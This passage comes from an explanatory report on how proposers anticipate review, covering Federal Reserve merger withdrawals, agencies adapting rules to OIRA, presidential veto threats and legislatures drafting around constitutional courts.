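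The court offered the letters as evidence that it pushed back, but the public radio station KBIA (2013) noted that they could also suggest it worked "hand in glove" with government lawyers, whom its staff met as often as two or three times a week. The number of changes doesn't show which reading is right, because it doesn't measure how much either side gave up. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the court's approval rate. Walton pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases, where federal courts use a similar draft procedure, authorised all but five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012.

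### Bank mergers

American banks need a regulator's approval to merge. The law requires regulators to consider competition, the banks' finances and management, the needs of the community and, since the 2008 financial crisis, the stability of the financial system (Kress 2020, *Modernizing Bank Merger Review*). The Federal Reserve reviews many of these mergers, as well as more routine requests, such as to open a branch.

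The Federal Reserve almost never denies a banking application. Its first semiannual report on applications (Federal Reserve, 2014) lists 6,032 approvals and one denial from 2009 to 2013. For 2021 to 2025, its *Banking Applications Semiannual Report* (2025) and *Bank Applications and M&A* give 4,121 approvals and three denials. But applicants withdrew 781 applications in the first period and 229 in the second.

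Some of these withdrawals were in effect refusals. The Federal Reserve (2014) described its general practice in a February 2014 letter to banks. When staff find a serious problem, they ask the applicant for more information, and the applicant often resolves the problem by providing it or changing the proposal. If the problem remains, staff tell the applicant that they will recommend denial to the Fed's governing board, so that the applicant can withdraw first, and most do. By the Fed's estimate, applicants withdrew about 700 filings from 2009 to 2012, more than a third of them (over 230) because of problems that would have led staff to recommend denial. The board did not deny any filings in those four years.

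For some later periods, it is possible to separate these cases from withdrawals for other reasons, using the Fed's reports, the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Details Approvals, Withdrawals of Applications* (2015) and a later item in the ABA Banking Journal:

| Period | Applications | Denied | Withdrawn | Withdrawn with problems for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | 630 | 1 | 42 | 12 |
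| Second half of 2014 | 629 | 0 | 52 | 17 |
| First half of 2016 | 625 | 0 | 42 | 22 |
| Second half of 2024 | 422 | 0 | 15 | 9 |

For the first three periods, the last column counts applicants who withdrew after hearing from staff. For 2024, the Fed said only that the nine applications raised issues relevant to the legal criteria. If the withdrawals in the first three rows count as refusals, the refusal rate rises from one in 1,884 to about one in 36. Most applications still go through, but many of them are routine, and mergers go through less often. In 2023 applicants withdrew 20 mergers while the Fed approved 96, though the Fed did not say how many of the 20 had run into objections.

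These applicants are responding to the staff's judgement, and the board never decides whether the staff were right. Sometimes regulators apply pressure more directly. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton, the banking companies FirstSun and HomeStreet announced in October 2024 that the Fed and the Texas banking regulator had asked them to withdraw their merger applications. The public learned of that request because the companies disclosed it, but applicants do not have to give the Fed a reason for withdrawing, and often don't.

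A withdrawal comes after filing, so it is a late concession and not anticipatory compliance, but later applicants can learn from it if someone explains the reasons. The 2014 letter listed the problems behind past withdrawals. For example, banks with poor ratings for safety or for lending in their communities faced serious obstacles, and the Fed generally took an unfavourable view of expansion funded by debt due within three years. A bank that read the letter could drop or restructure a deal without ever contacting the Fed.

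It is hard to tell whether banks did. Withdrawals fell from 17% of applications in 2009 to 7% in the first half of 2014, but most of the drop came before the letter, as the banking system recovered from the financial crisis. The share was 9% in 2023 and 4% in 2025. The Fed also offers pre-filing review, but doesn't commit itself to an outcome. It handled only 12 of these reviews in the second half of 2024, mostly for mergers, and it notes that some never lead to an application. That is a small number compared with the 422 formal decisions, but less so compared with the 50 mergers the Fed approved in those six months.

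The Fed promised in 2014 to publish the main reasons for withdrawals twice a year. It no longer issues the separate report, and its figures for 2025 list 38 withdrawals but give no reasons for them. Banking Dive reported that the Fed's inspector general had also found that staff did not track some key milestones in their reviews.

Advocates of tougher merger review and advocates of faster approval both cite the Fed's lack of denials. The community lending group NCRC, which wants tougher review, counted more than 3,000 consecutive approvals of announced mergers from 2006 to 2017, against almost 500 withdrawals. Kress argues that regulators have become more permissive over time, in which case banks would have little need to hold back. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) take the approvals as a sign that the system works. In a letter to the Fed, they described most of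 the mergers that reach regulators as "survivors of a substantial vetting process," and said that public sources such as past decisions and the 2014 letter make the outcome easier to predict. CeFPro's *Republicans Push Fed to Speed Bank Mergers* (2026) reports that they want quicker approvals. But if banks abandon bad mergers early because they expect a careful review, a less careful one would give them less reason to do so.

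## What agencies change when they expect review

If the solvent agency's staff are sure the president's office will return a limit of 5, they have other options besides proposing 20. They could commission a better economic study and propose 15. They could publish nonbinding advice to water companies instead of a rule. They could regulate a few water systems at a time so that no single rule looks expensive, hold the draft until after the next election, or give up on solvents altogether.

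Agencies practice anticipatory compliance when they soften a limit or improve a study to win the office's approval. They can also avoid the office by issuing advice or piecemeal rules, which leaves their policy much as it was. Neither response produces a veto, although compliance gives the reviewer influence over a decision and avoidance takes it away.

### Softening the rule

*Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (Potter 2013) models a rule as the product of two adjustments. The agency first adjusts its proposal to what Congress and the president want, and later changes it in response to interest groups. The public can see the second adjustment by comparing the proposal with the final rule, but much of the evidence for the first comes from officials' own accounts, such as those the transport officials gave in 1996.

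*OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes an agency publicly changing a rule's content. In 1988 the Department of Health and Human Services was finishing a rule requiring clinics to keep federally funded family planning separate from abortion services. Commenters argued that the rule needed a full economic analysis. The department replaced its fixed test of separation with one that weighed all the circumstances, then argued that the costs had become too speculative to analyse. The administration favoured the rule, so the department probably wanted to avoid work and delay more than it feared refusal.

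Most drafts still change during OIRA's review. Ten of the 12 in GAO's 2009 study did, and Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, report changes to over 90% of economically significant rules (those above the $100 million threshold) and over 70% of all rules OIRA reviews. Either agencies often misjudge what OIRA will accept, or they submit drafts with something left to concede, as proposers with a second chance do in the bargaining models.

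### Working harder on what the reviewer can see

The take-it-or-leave-it model ignored how well an agency does its work, which is the focus of *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007). In its model, the agency and the reviewer disagree about how good the status quo is, but both prefer a better-made rule, such as one that cuts the same pollution at a lower cost. The agency decides whether to write a rule and how much work to put into it. The reviewer sees only some of that work and can only approve or reject the rule.

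Reviewers differ in what they can judge well. A court can check whether an agency followed the right procedures and answered its critics, but it may be poor at judging the science. OIRA's staff can check costs and benefits that have a price, but they may be worse at judging environmental harm or fairness.

The agency never files a rule that it expects the reviewer to reject, because its work would be wasted. It does enough visible work to win approval. Hidden work can't influence the reviewer, so the agency does it only to improve the rule, and stops when further improvement isn't worth the effort. Each extra hour is harder to spare than the one before, so an agency that has to do more visible work does less hidden work. The reviewer knows this, and estimates the hidden work from the visible work.

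An example invented for this report shows the effect. Suppose *v* units of visible work and *h* units of hidden work produce a rule of quality 24*v* − *v*² + 24*h* − *h*², so that each extra unit of either kind adds less than the last. The work costs the agency (*v* + *h*)². Without a reviewer, the agency does 4 units of each. The quality is 160 and the cost is 64, which leaves it with 96.

The agency now faces a reviewer who values the status quo at 171 and so refuses anything worse. If the agency does *v* units of visible work, its best choice of hidden work is 6 − *v*/2 units. To bring the quality up to 171, it must do at least 6 units of visible work, and it then does 3 units of hidden work. The cost rises to 81, and the agency is left with 90.

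Review has improved the rule and made the agency work harder, but it has also led the agency to put too much of its effort into work the reviewer can see. Dividing the same 9 units equally between visible and hidden work would have produced a quality of 175.5, which both sides would prefer. The agency can't get approval that way, because a reviewer who saw 4.5 units of visible work would expect only 3.75 units of hidden work and would refuse. In the solvent case, the agency might produce long tables of costs and benefits and spend too little time asking inspectors whether they could enforce the limit.

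The agency's response depends on how much it values the status quo. If that value is below 90, the agency does the extra visible work. If it is between 90 and 96, the agency abandons a rule it would have written without a reviewer. Some abandoned rules would have suited both sides. For example, if the reviewer valued the status quo at 174, no amount of visible work would be enough, because the quality would never exceed 172.8. The equal division of 9 units would still suit both sides if the reviewer could verify it.

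This gives the agency a reason to be open. If the reviewer could see all the work, the agency could reach 171 at a cost of about 76 instead of 81. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore recommend making disclosure easier and reviewers more expert, rather than forcing agencies to disclose. They warn that their analysis may fit less well if an agency mainly pursues goals the reviewer finds objectionable, because such an agency could have good reason to hide what it is doing.

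### When this kind of review helps

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish slack, in which an agency does too little work, from drift, in which it pursues goals that society doesn't share.

In their pure case of slack, society values the status quo as the agency does, and doesn't mind how hard the agency works. In their pure case of drift, society values the status quo as the reviewer does, and it counts the agency's work as a real cost, perhaps because the staff could have been doing something else useful. In the invented example, society's payoffs are:

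| What happens | Slack | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 160 | 96 |
| The agency does the extra visible work | 171 | 90 |
| The agency gives up | 92 | 171 |

The bottom row is for an agency that values the status quo at 92, and the middle row is for one that values it at less than 90.

If slack is the problem, society gains from a reviewer who is more sceptical of new rules than society is, as long as the agency doesn't give up. But the best reviewer is only slightly less strict than a harmful one. If the agency values the status quo at 85, it will meet the reviewer's demands up to about 172.5. A reviewer who demanded slightly more would make it give up, and society's payoff would fall to 85. Someone choosing a reviewer without knowing this limit would risk a large loss to gain one or two points over the reviewer in the table.

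If drift is the problem, review helps only by stopping the rule. Making the agency improve the rule is worse than having no review, because the reviewer still considers the improved rule no better than the status quo, and the extra work has used society's resources. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that review in this case can never beat the better of two simpler policies, abolishing review and banning the rule.

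That result is a problem for anyone who supports review mainly as a way to correct agencies with the wrong goals. But it depends on the reviewer having only a veto and being unable to credibly demand more than a minimal improvement on the status quo. OIRA also suggests changes to a rule's text, so it may be able to correct drift in ways the model leaves out.

### Keeping the rule away from the reviewer

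An agency could try to avoid review by understating a rule's cost or splitting the rule into parts to stay below the $100 million threshold. A rule above the threshold needs a detailed analysis of costs and benefits, while OIRA reviews smaller rules only if they are significant for another reason.

*OIRA Avoidance* examined whether agencies had initially understated the significance of rules that OIRA reviewed as economically significant between 2000 and 2010. It compared each rule's final label with the one the agency gave it when first listing it in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly catalogue of planned rules. At the EPA, 16 of 78 rules had started with a lower label that would not have made them subject to review. The same was true of three of ten rules at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and four of 22 at the Department of the Interior. Interior's relabelled rules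 covered disputed subjects such as oil royalties and abandoned mines, while its routine rules on hunting migratory birds kept their labels.

These figures are weak evidence of strategy. Some of the relabelled EPA rules had started with no decision about their significance, and five of the 78 moved in the opposite direction. Mendelson and Wiener point out that the Agenda lists rules at an early stage, when an agency may not know what they will cost. A better test would use the label the agency gave each rule when submitting it to OIRA. The method also covers only rules that OIRA reviewed, so it misses any case in which an agency avoided review, as the note acknowledges.

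The note includes differing accounts from two former heads of OIRA on whether agencies avoided review deliberately. Donald Arbuckle, who spent much of his career there and was acting administrator under two presidents, said they did and that the EPA was particularly good at it. Sally Katzen, who led the office from 1993 to 1998, thought agencies mostly made mistakes. She also remembered checking, before the 1993 order took effect, whether many rules came close to $100 million, and finding that few did. Most were either far below that amount or several times above it, so a small understatement would rarely have helped an agency avoid review.

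Agencies can also make policy in a form that OIRA doesn't normally review. Jennifer Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013) describes agencies using guidance documents, which explain an agency's policy without binding anyone, or deciding individual cases instead of writing a general rule. Agencies that do submit a rule can make it harder to review by explaining its costs badly, filing just before a legal deadline or recruiting allies elsewhere in government. Mendelson and Wiener extend the list to twelve types of tactic. An agency might make policy through enforcement, settle a lawsuit on terms that oblige it to regulate, adopt a private body's standards or leave the states to set their own. It might also combine several rules into one complicated package, or even become an independent agency, outside OIRA's reach.

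An agency that deceives OIRA will need its approval for other rules later, and companies that dislike a split rule or a guidance document are likely to tell OIRA about it. For a time, the EPA agreed to send OIRA rules costing over $25 million, partly to discourage splitting. Mendelson and Wiener therefore suspect that the tactics scholars discuss most are among the least likely to succeed, namely splitting rules, understating costs and issuing guidance. They expect enforcement and settlements to escape review more often, because OIRA would find them harder to detect or undo. They present this as a conjecture and take no position on whether avoidance is common.

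Evidence is mixed on whether agencies use guidance to avoid review. OIRA says it has the right to review important guidance, but its records from 1998 to May 2013 show no more than eight reviews a year of documents with "guidance" in the title, compared with hundreds for rules. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services used guidance to say which medical services health insurance had to cover under the Affordable Care Act. OIRA saw and cleared the document, but critics objected that the department had escaped the cost-benefit analysis a rule would have needed. Connor Raso, however, found little sign that agencies used guidance to escape the public comment process for rules, and thought critics had generalised from a few bad cases. An agency that does choose guidance to escape scrutiny may be trying to avoid public comment or the courts, and may escape OIRA only as a side effect.

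### Using procedure and timing

In *Bending the Rules*, Rachel Potter studies how agencies use their choices within the formal process to discourage opposition. An agency can decide how to present a rule, how long to take comments and when to publish. In the mid-1990s, for example, the Food and Drug Administration presented its tobacco rule as a matter of children's health, although most of the harm fell on adult smokers. Potter compares these tactics to handing work to a busy boss late on a Friday, when the boss still has to approve it but has less time and energy to object.

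Bremer writes in *Making the Invisible Visible* that Potter's data cover nearly 11,000 proposed rules, issued from 1995 to 2014 by 135 bureaus in cabinet departments and 15 independent agencies. According to the Cato Institute, agencies eventually finalised about 84% of them. The data would not include rules that agencies abandoned before proposing them.

For one test, Potter took about 2,900 of these rules and measured the length of each preamble, in which the agency explains itself, and the readability of each short summary. Potter expected agencies facing opposition to write less readable summaries and longer preambles, which look thorough and are tiring to read. Potter counted a president as opposed if the president's party was usually hostile to the agency's mission, and Congress as opposed if a party usually hostile to that mission was united and controlled at least one chamber. Courts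 counted as a threat if they decided many cases in the agency's area.

Bell, in *Bending the Rules: Procedural Politicking or Bureaucratic Perfidy*, sets out the results:

| Source of possible opposition | Preamble | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| President | Longer, but only if interest groups also opposed the rule | No clear change |
| Congress | Longer, but only if interest groups also opposed the rule | No clear change |
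| Courts | Longer whether or not groups opposed the rule, and more so if they did | Less readable, but only modestly |

Bell thinks this pattern fits an honest explanation about as well. Courts expect agencies to give detailed reasons, so an agency that expects a lawsuit will write more. OIRA and Congress receive the same preamble, so they would get a longer one even if the agency wrote it only for judges. Bell suggests checking whether preambles also grow when Congress is hostile but the courts are inactive. It would also have been easier for an agency that wanted to hide what it was doing to make the summary unclear, and that barely happened.

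Potter, in *Bending the Rules Symposium Response*, answers that an agency trying only to write the best rule would write the same preamble whoever was in power. Writing more to satisfy a court is already strategic, though not necessarily dishonest. Part of the disagreement is about the word "strategic". In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's terms, a preamble is visible work, and the agency in their model does more visible work to win approval. A preamble's length can't show whether the agency improved the rule, padded the text or neglected work that nobody would see.

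Potter also concedes that the measures of opposition are indirect. They show when the president, Congress or the courts were likely to object, but not whether the officials writing a particular rule expected objections.

Agencies can also choose when to act. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), Potter argues that they hurry to lock in a rule when the political climate is favourable and wait when it isn't. An agency might hold a draft until OIRA has a friendlier head, or schedule the comment period for a congressional recess. An agency waiting for an election is hard to distinguish from one taking an extra year to gather evidence.

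### Dropping the rule

If review makes agencies give up on rules, those under heavier review should propose fewer of them. Acs and Cameron (2013) tested this in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance" in the Agencies?*, using 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions from 1995 to 2010. They measured how heavily each agency was reviewed by the share of its major rules that OIRA examined, and they counted the rules each agency started in each two-year Congress.

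A president who is hostile to regulation can order tougher reviews and also appoint agency heads who don't want to regulate. Either could reduce the number of rules, so simply comparing presidents wouldn't show which was responsible. Acs and Cameron separated the two by comparing executive agencies with the commissions, which were then exempt from OIRA's review although presidents still appointed their members. A fall in both groups would suggest that appointments were responsible, while a fall only in the executive agencies would suggest that review was.

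Acs and Cameron found no evidence that heavier review reduced the number of economically significant rules. OIRA under George W. Bush had clearly targeted agencies with liberal missions, such as the EPA and the Department of Education, but those agencies did not start fewer big rules as a result. Smaller rules did become less common under Bush, but this happened in the commissions too, so they attributed it to appointments.

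There was no clear evidence that agencies split big rules into small ones either. Agencies under heavier review started more small rules, but the number of big rules didn't fall significantly, as it should have if agencies were splitting them. The increase in small rules was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out rules with legal deadlines, or when it left out the seven agencies that wrote the most rules.

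Some earlier research had similar findings. Anne Joseph O'Connell's 2008 study of ten agencies found that those under the president's control proposed no fewer rules under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took, according to a review in Jotwell.

Together these results cast serious doubt on the claim that White House review makes agencies abandon large numbers of important rules, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The average agency in Acs and Cameron's data started only about two economically significant rules per Congress, which makes changes hard to detect. Their main estimate of the effect of review on these rules was negative, but its margin of error was wide enough to include both a substantial fall and an increase.

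The comparison with commissions also assumes that appointments affect both groups equally. In those years a president generally couldn't dismiss commissioners over policy, so appointments may have affected the commissions less. Because the main estimates gave each agency its own baseline, they would miss any restraint that stayed the same throughout the period. If an agency learned in the 1980s not to attempt a certain kind of rule and never tried again, that restraint would not have changed its count between 1995 and 2010.

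A count of rules is even weaker evidence of their content. Suppose a solvent limit of 5 would cost $400 million a year and a limit of 20 would cost $150 million. Each counts as one economically significant rule, so the count would stay the same if the agency switched from the first to the second because it expected OIRA to object. Acs and Cameron give a more favourable example, in which an agency expecting review works harder and cuts a rule's cost from $500 million to $300 million without losing any of its benefits. The count would stay the same there too. Their results are therefore evidence against agencies dropping or splitting many big rules, but not against agencies softening or improving them.

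They would have preferred to measure how strict each rule was, or its benefits minus its costs, but lacked suitable data. They could cite almost no earlier studies of how agencies produce rules that had examined the rules' content in detail, apart from a 1986 study of the EPA.

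## How legislatures draft for presidents and courts

Little research shows how review changes the content of rules, partly because agencies' early drafts are usually private. Bills are easier to study because their text changes in public as they move through committees and floor votes, and a president who dislikes a bill often says so before it passes. Researchers can compare a bill's contents before and after a veto threat, but they can't see the provisions that legislators never wrote down because they knew the president would object.

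### How often presidents refuse

US presidents vetoed 434 bills from 1945 to 1992. This was only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills under divided government, when the president's party doesn't control both houses.

Most bills are too minor to provoke a president. Of the roughly 17,000 laws enacted in those years, Cameron and colleagues classed nearly 15,000 as minor because a standard yearbook on Congress left them out of its annual summary. A raw count of vetoes also gives trivial and important bills equal weight. In June 1947 President Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labour law that Congress then enacted over his objection. A week later he vetoed a bill for the relief of one boy's guardian.

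Veto rates don't show how often Congress softened a bill in advance. Every president has had the veto power, so researchers can't measure this by comparing presidents who had it with presidents who didn't.

Vetoes are more common under divided government, as the bargaining models would suggest. From 1950 to 2008, presidents vetoed an average of just over 12 public bills per two-year Congress under divided government and about 3.5 under unified government. But Cameron found that models based on the ideological distance between the two sides explained the number of vetoes very poorly. The size of the opposition's House majority explained it much better, with about one extra veto for each percentage point of seats above half. Cameron calls this something of a puzzle because majority size has no direct role in the bargaining models.

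### What changes after a threat

Presidents threaten to veto far more bills than they veto. To see what the threats achieve, Cameron and colleagues traced the history of the 443 bills they had used to test the rival theories of threats. Presidents had vetoed 162 of these bills and signed the other 281. The vetoed group included every vetoed bill that was more than minor, not counting bills that Congress had revised and passed again after an earlier veto. The signed bills were a random sample. Coders looked for threats in presidential papers, the yearbook and two newspapers, then checked whether the final text met the president's objections.

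Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the bills. Congress gave way completely on 10 and partly on 63, and made no visible concession on 33. These counts make threats look less effective than they were, because the sample contains every vetoed bill but only about one in eight of the signed ones, and presidents vetoed all 33 bills without concessions. If each bill is weighted by the number of bills it represents, Congress conceded something on about 90% of the threatened bills.

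In many of the 33 exceptions, the sponsors were probably drafting for a two-thirds majority and not for the president, since Congress overrode six of the vetoes and came within ten votes of overriding another 12. Even so, the 90% figure covers only bills that passed, so it leaves out any that a threat may have stopped. It also counts a small concession the same as a large one.

More recent work follows individual provisions. Since 1985 the White House has sent congressional leaders written Statements of Administration Policy, some of which threaten a veto. According to Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric*, these threats always propose changes that would let the president sign, so they are counter-offers. A legislator can read what the president says he would sign instead of having to guess.

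Guenther and Kernell (2021), in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, counted 844 bills, excluding annual spending bills, that presidents threatened to veto from 1985 to 2016. More than three-quarters never reached the president. Of the 186 that did, presidents signed 133, and Congress enacted eight more by overriding a veto. Guenther and Kernell traced the provisions of those 186 bills and found that veto threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted. Comparable provisions that were not targeted were much more likely to survive.

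Veto threats also help remove riders, the unrelated policies that legislators often attach to the annual spending bills that keep the government running. Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills*, studied 989 riders and estimated that a threat raised the chance of removal before final passage from 18% to 58%. In theory, such threats should have little effect, because a president would find it hard to justify vetoing a whole spending bill over one rider.

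The effect came from the Senate, with little or none in the House. Threatened riders were more likely to meet a filibuster, the delaying tactic a Senate minority can use to block a bill. Hassell and Kernell conclude that the president's allies in Congress learn from a threat which provisions to fight, so a threat can succeed even if the bill's sponsors learn nothing from it. The usual bargaining model leaves this out because it treats Congress as a single proposer that learns something about the president.

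Counting the provisions removed after a veto threat may overstate the president's influence. Presidents choose which provisions to threaten, and they may prefer fights they expect to win. Legislators can also add a provision they don't much want so that they have something to give up. Comparing threatened provisions with similar unthreatened ones helps only if researchers can recognise which ones are similar in these respects.

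Counting failed bills is even less reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* covers nearly 350 written threats against bills other than spending bills. Only 53 of those threats were followed by the bill reaching the president. But Guenther and Kernell found that 58% of unthreatened bills that passed one house never reached the president either. The Congressional Research Service also did not track whether threatened bills later became part of other legislation.

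The wording of veto threats gives another reason for caution about concluding that they kill bills. Some threats are that the president will veto the bill, and others are only that senior advisers would recommend a veto. The stronger wording is a more reliable sign of a veto. Bush and Obama vetoed 12 of the 17 bills that reached them after the stronger wording, but only three of the 36 that reached them after the weaker. If threats killed bills, the stronger wording should have killed more of them. But about a quarter of the stronger threats ended with a bill on the president's desk, compared with about an eighth of the weaker ones. Presidents may save the stronger wording for bills that Congress seems determined to pass.

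Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether there was a warning. In 2026 Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, proposed amendments to bills that would have let public employees bargain collectively. The legislature let the amendments fail, which sent the original bills back to Spanberger, and she decided to veto them. One critic told Cardinal News, in *Spanberger will veto collective bargaining bill, future of cannabis legislation uncertain* (2026), that the governor should have raised objections "while we were legislating." Spanberger maintained that her position had been clear.

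### Movement without a threat

When Congress revises a vetoed bill and passes it again, researchers can estimate from the votes alone how far the bill moved. Suppose existing law is at 0 on a left-right line and the first bill is at 1. Legislators whose preferred policy is below 0.5 are closer to existing law and vote no, while the others vote yes. This dividing point is always halfway between existing law and the bill, so if it is 0.4 for the second version, the bill must have moved to 0.8. Cameron reports that shifts towards the president were common in these sequences and apparently substantial, though Congress made these concessions after a veto rather than in anticipation of one.

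It is harder to tell whether bills change when nobody has threatened or vetoed anything. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, tested this with congressional votes from 1961 to 1986. They treated each president's announced positions as votes so they could place presidents, legislators, proposals and existing law on the same left-right scale. The take-it-or-leave-it model predicts that a proposer will compromise whenever existing law is closer to the president than the proposer is.

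That condition held for 778 of the 5,090 successful proposals in their data. McCarty and Poole then estimated from the proposals themselves which ones appeared to accommodate the president, and found only 156 that more likely than not did. Those 156 roughly fit the model's prediction, in that a proposal's distance from the president depended heavily on how far existing law was from the president. This relationship was much weaker among the other proposals.

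They thought some of the gap might arise because Congress is unsure what a president will accept and may gamble. The data include amendments as well as whole bills, and a president is unlikely to veto a large bill over a minor amendment, so the figure of 156 probably understates how often Congress accommodates a president on matters worth a veto. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that legislators quietly adjust whenever the model predicts they will.

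### Bills written to be vetoed

In the take-it-or-leave-it model, a proposer makes no proposal if the reviewer would reject everything the proposer prefers to the status quo. Legislators in that position often pass a bill anyway, because voters are watching.

The standard example of Congress choosing to face a veto rather than accommodate the president is the Family and Medical Leave Act. A Democratic Congress sent it to President George H. W. Bush just before the 1992 election, although Bush had publicly opposed it and the Democrats didn't have the votes to override him. Bush vetoed the bill, and the Democrats campaigned on the veto, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993. Accommodating Bush would have given them a weaker law a few months earlier and lost them a campaign issue.

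Vetoes can lower a president's approval, as this strategy requires. Cameron reports that Groseclose and McCarty, who developed the theory of blame-game vetoes, compared vetoes with presidential approval ratings from 1956 to 1992. They found that major vetoes under divided government lowered approval, while minor vetoes and vetoes under unified government did not.

Nobody can observe Congress's intentions directly, so researchers look for signs such as a prominent bill, an approaching presidential election and an attempted override that was bound to fail. Relatively few twentieth-century vetoes meet the strict version of this test that Cameron and Gibson (2020) describe in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*.

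Cameron and Gibson think legislating for show has since become routine. If both sides were bargaining seriously, Congress would attempt an override only when the vote was likely to be close. But of the 40 attempts that failed in the House from 1975 to 2018, 24 fell short by more than a tenth of the votes required, as did 10 of the 22 that failed in the Senate. Only 34 votes in more than four decades were this hopeless, so the vetoes themselves are modest evidence of a change.

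Repeated bills are better evidence. The House voted 54 times to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in the four years after Republicans won the chamber in 2010. The Democratic Senate was certain to ignore these bills, and a serious bargainer would have offered a concession or moved on. Wanting to blame the Democrats doesn't fully explain the repetition either, because the first vote could have shown voters which side was blocking repeal.

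Cameron and Gibson argue that legislators repeatedly passed doomed bills to show their party's most committed supporters that they would work hard for its programme when it finally had a chance of passing. Promises would not convince these supporters, because anyone can make them. Passing doomed bills takes time, and a legislator who believes in the cause gives up that time more readily than one who only wants to stay in office, so the wasted effort shows commitment. Cameron and Gibson sketch this as a model without proving its results.

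Together, these accounts suggest that a bill written to fail is most attractive when no compromise would leave its sponsors better off than existing law does, when the issue is prominent enough for an audience to notice, and when the sponsors expect to win more power soon. Polarised parties and divided government make the first condition more common. A legislator who wants a law this year and has something to trade still has good reason to accommodate the president. Both kinds of bargaining continue, and Cameron and Gibson think the older models still predict fairly well which laws eventually pass.

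Cameron and Gibson worry more about the work that legislators neglect. Some of the best-prepared US laws came from members who spent years refining a bill while it had no chance of passing. Legislators busy with symbolic repeal bills have less time for such work, and Cameron and Gibson speculate that this may be why Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act once they could.

### Drafting for a constitutional court

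US federal courts decide only actual disputes between parties and refuse to give advisory opinions, so a legislature may wait years to learn whether a law is valid. Many European countries instead gave constitutional questions to a special court outside the ordinary judiciary, as Alec Stone Sweet explains in *Governing with Judges* (2000). In some of these courts, elected politicians can challenge a law before it has harmed anyone.

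In France, 60 members of either house can send a newly passed law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. In Germany, a state government or a large enough minority in the Bundestag, the lower house, can challenge a law in the Federal Constitutional Court without waiting for it to harm someone. A party about to lose a vote can therefore threaten a court challenge, and the majority may drop the parts of its bill most vulnerable to one.

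Stone Sweet calls this self-restraint autolimitation. Another political scientist, Georg Vanberg, whom Engst quotes, says it occurs when a legislature "censors its own behavior preemptively in anticipation of judicial review." Legislators who lose in court also have to find time to pass the law again, and the public defeat embarrasses them.

How much legislators have to guess about what a court will accept depends on the constitution. Hans Kelsen, the jurist who designed Austria's constitutional court of 1920, expected such courts to enforce fairly definite rules about who could make which laws. He wanted constitutions to leave out open-ended ideals such as justice and equality, because judges who enforced them would be making policy. After the Second World War, European countries adopted enforceable charters of rights anyway, so legislators who can look up whether parliament has the power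 to tax still have to predict whether a court will find a particular tax unequal.

For *Pushing Boundaries*, Schroeder (2022) interviewed former German ministers and members of the Bundestag about how they made these predictions. They relied on the Court's earlier rulings and on independent experts who testified about bills, but they did not always follow the advice. One senior lawmaker said the question was "how great is the risk that I am willing to take?" In December 2008 the Bundestag let police secretly monitor suspects' online activity, although the Court had struck down a state law with virtually the same provisions months earlier and constitutional lawyers had warned that it would strike down this one too.

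Schroeder's explanation is that a court cannot enforce its own rulings. Some majorities would obey a ruling against them and others would evade it, and the court can't be sure which kind it faces. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of being unconstitutional. An obedient majority gains 1 if the law survives and loses 3 if the court strikes it down. If the court struck down every unconstitutional law, an obedient majority would drop the bill, but a defiant one would pass it anyway. The court loses 1 if an unconstitutional law stays in force, and another 1 if the majority openly defies it.

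Suppose also that the court initially thinks a quarter of majorities are defiant. If only defiant majorities passed such risky bills, the court would recognize them as defiant and back down, which would tempt obedient majorities to pass the bills too. In the model's equilibrium, obedient majorities pass a third of these bills. When the court sees one, it puts the chance that the majority is defiant at one half, and it strikes down an unconstitutional law only half the time. By passing risky bills, majorities get the court to accept some laws it would otherwise strike down.

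The German record is consistent with this. Schroeder studied federal laws passed from 1977 to 2015 that the Court later reviewed, and found that the Court was less inclined to strike down a law if its sponsors had dismissed credible advice that it was unconstitutional. Lawmakers may dismiss advice mainly when they have good reason to think it is wrong, which would produce a similar pattern without any deference by the Court. But the finding supports Engst's complaint that research on autolimitation has looked almost entirely at politicians and neglected the court's strategy.

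### Comparing reviewers

US states have different supreme courts at the same time, so researchers can compare them in a way they can't compare presidents. Laura Langer and Paul Brace did this in *The Preemptive Power of State Supreme Courts* (2005) and found that a state's high court affects the adoption of abortion and death-penalty laws even before it has ruled on them. Their design can detect laws that a legislature never passed, which a comparison of drafts would miss.

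It has more trouble showing why the law is missing. Many states elect their judges, so the same voters may choose both a court and a legislature that dislike the death penalty. The comparison therefore depends on separating the court's views from those of the legislature and the public. Adoption is also a yes-or-no measure, so it doesn't capture cases where a legislature adopts an abortion law but narrows it to protect it from the court.

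Brandice Canes-Wrone applied a similar idea to an agency in *Bureaucratic Decisions and the Composition of the Lower Courts* (2003). The US Army Corps of Engineers decides whether landowners may build on wetlands, and its decisions can be challenged in federal court. Canes-Wrone found that the Corps was less likely to grant a permit when the lower-court judges who might hear a challenge were more liberal.

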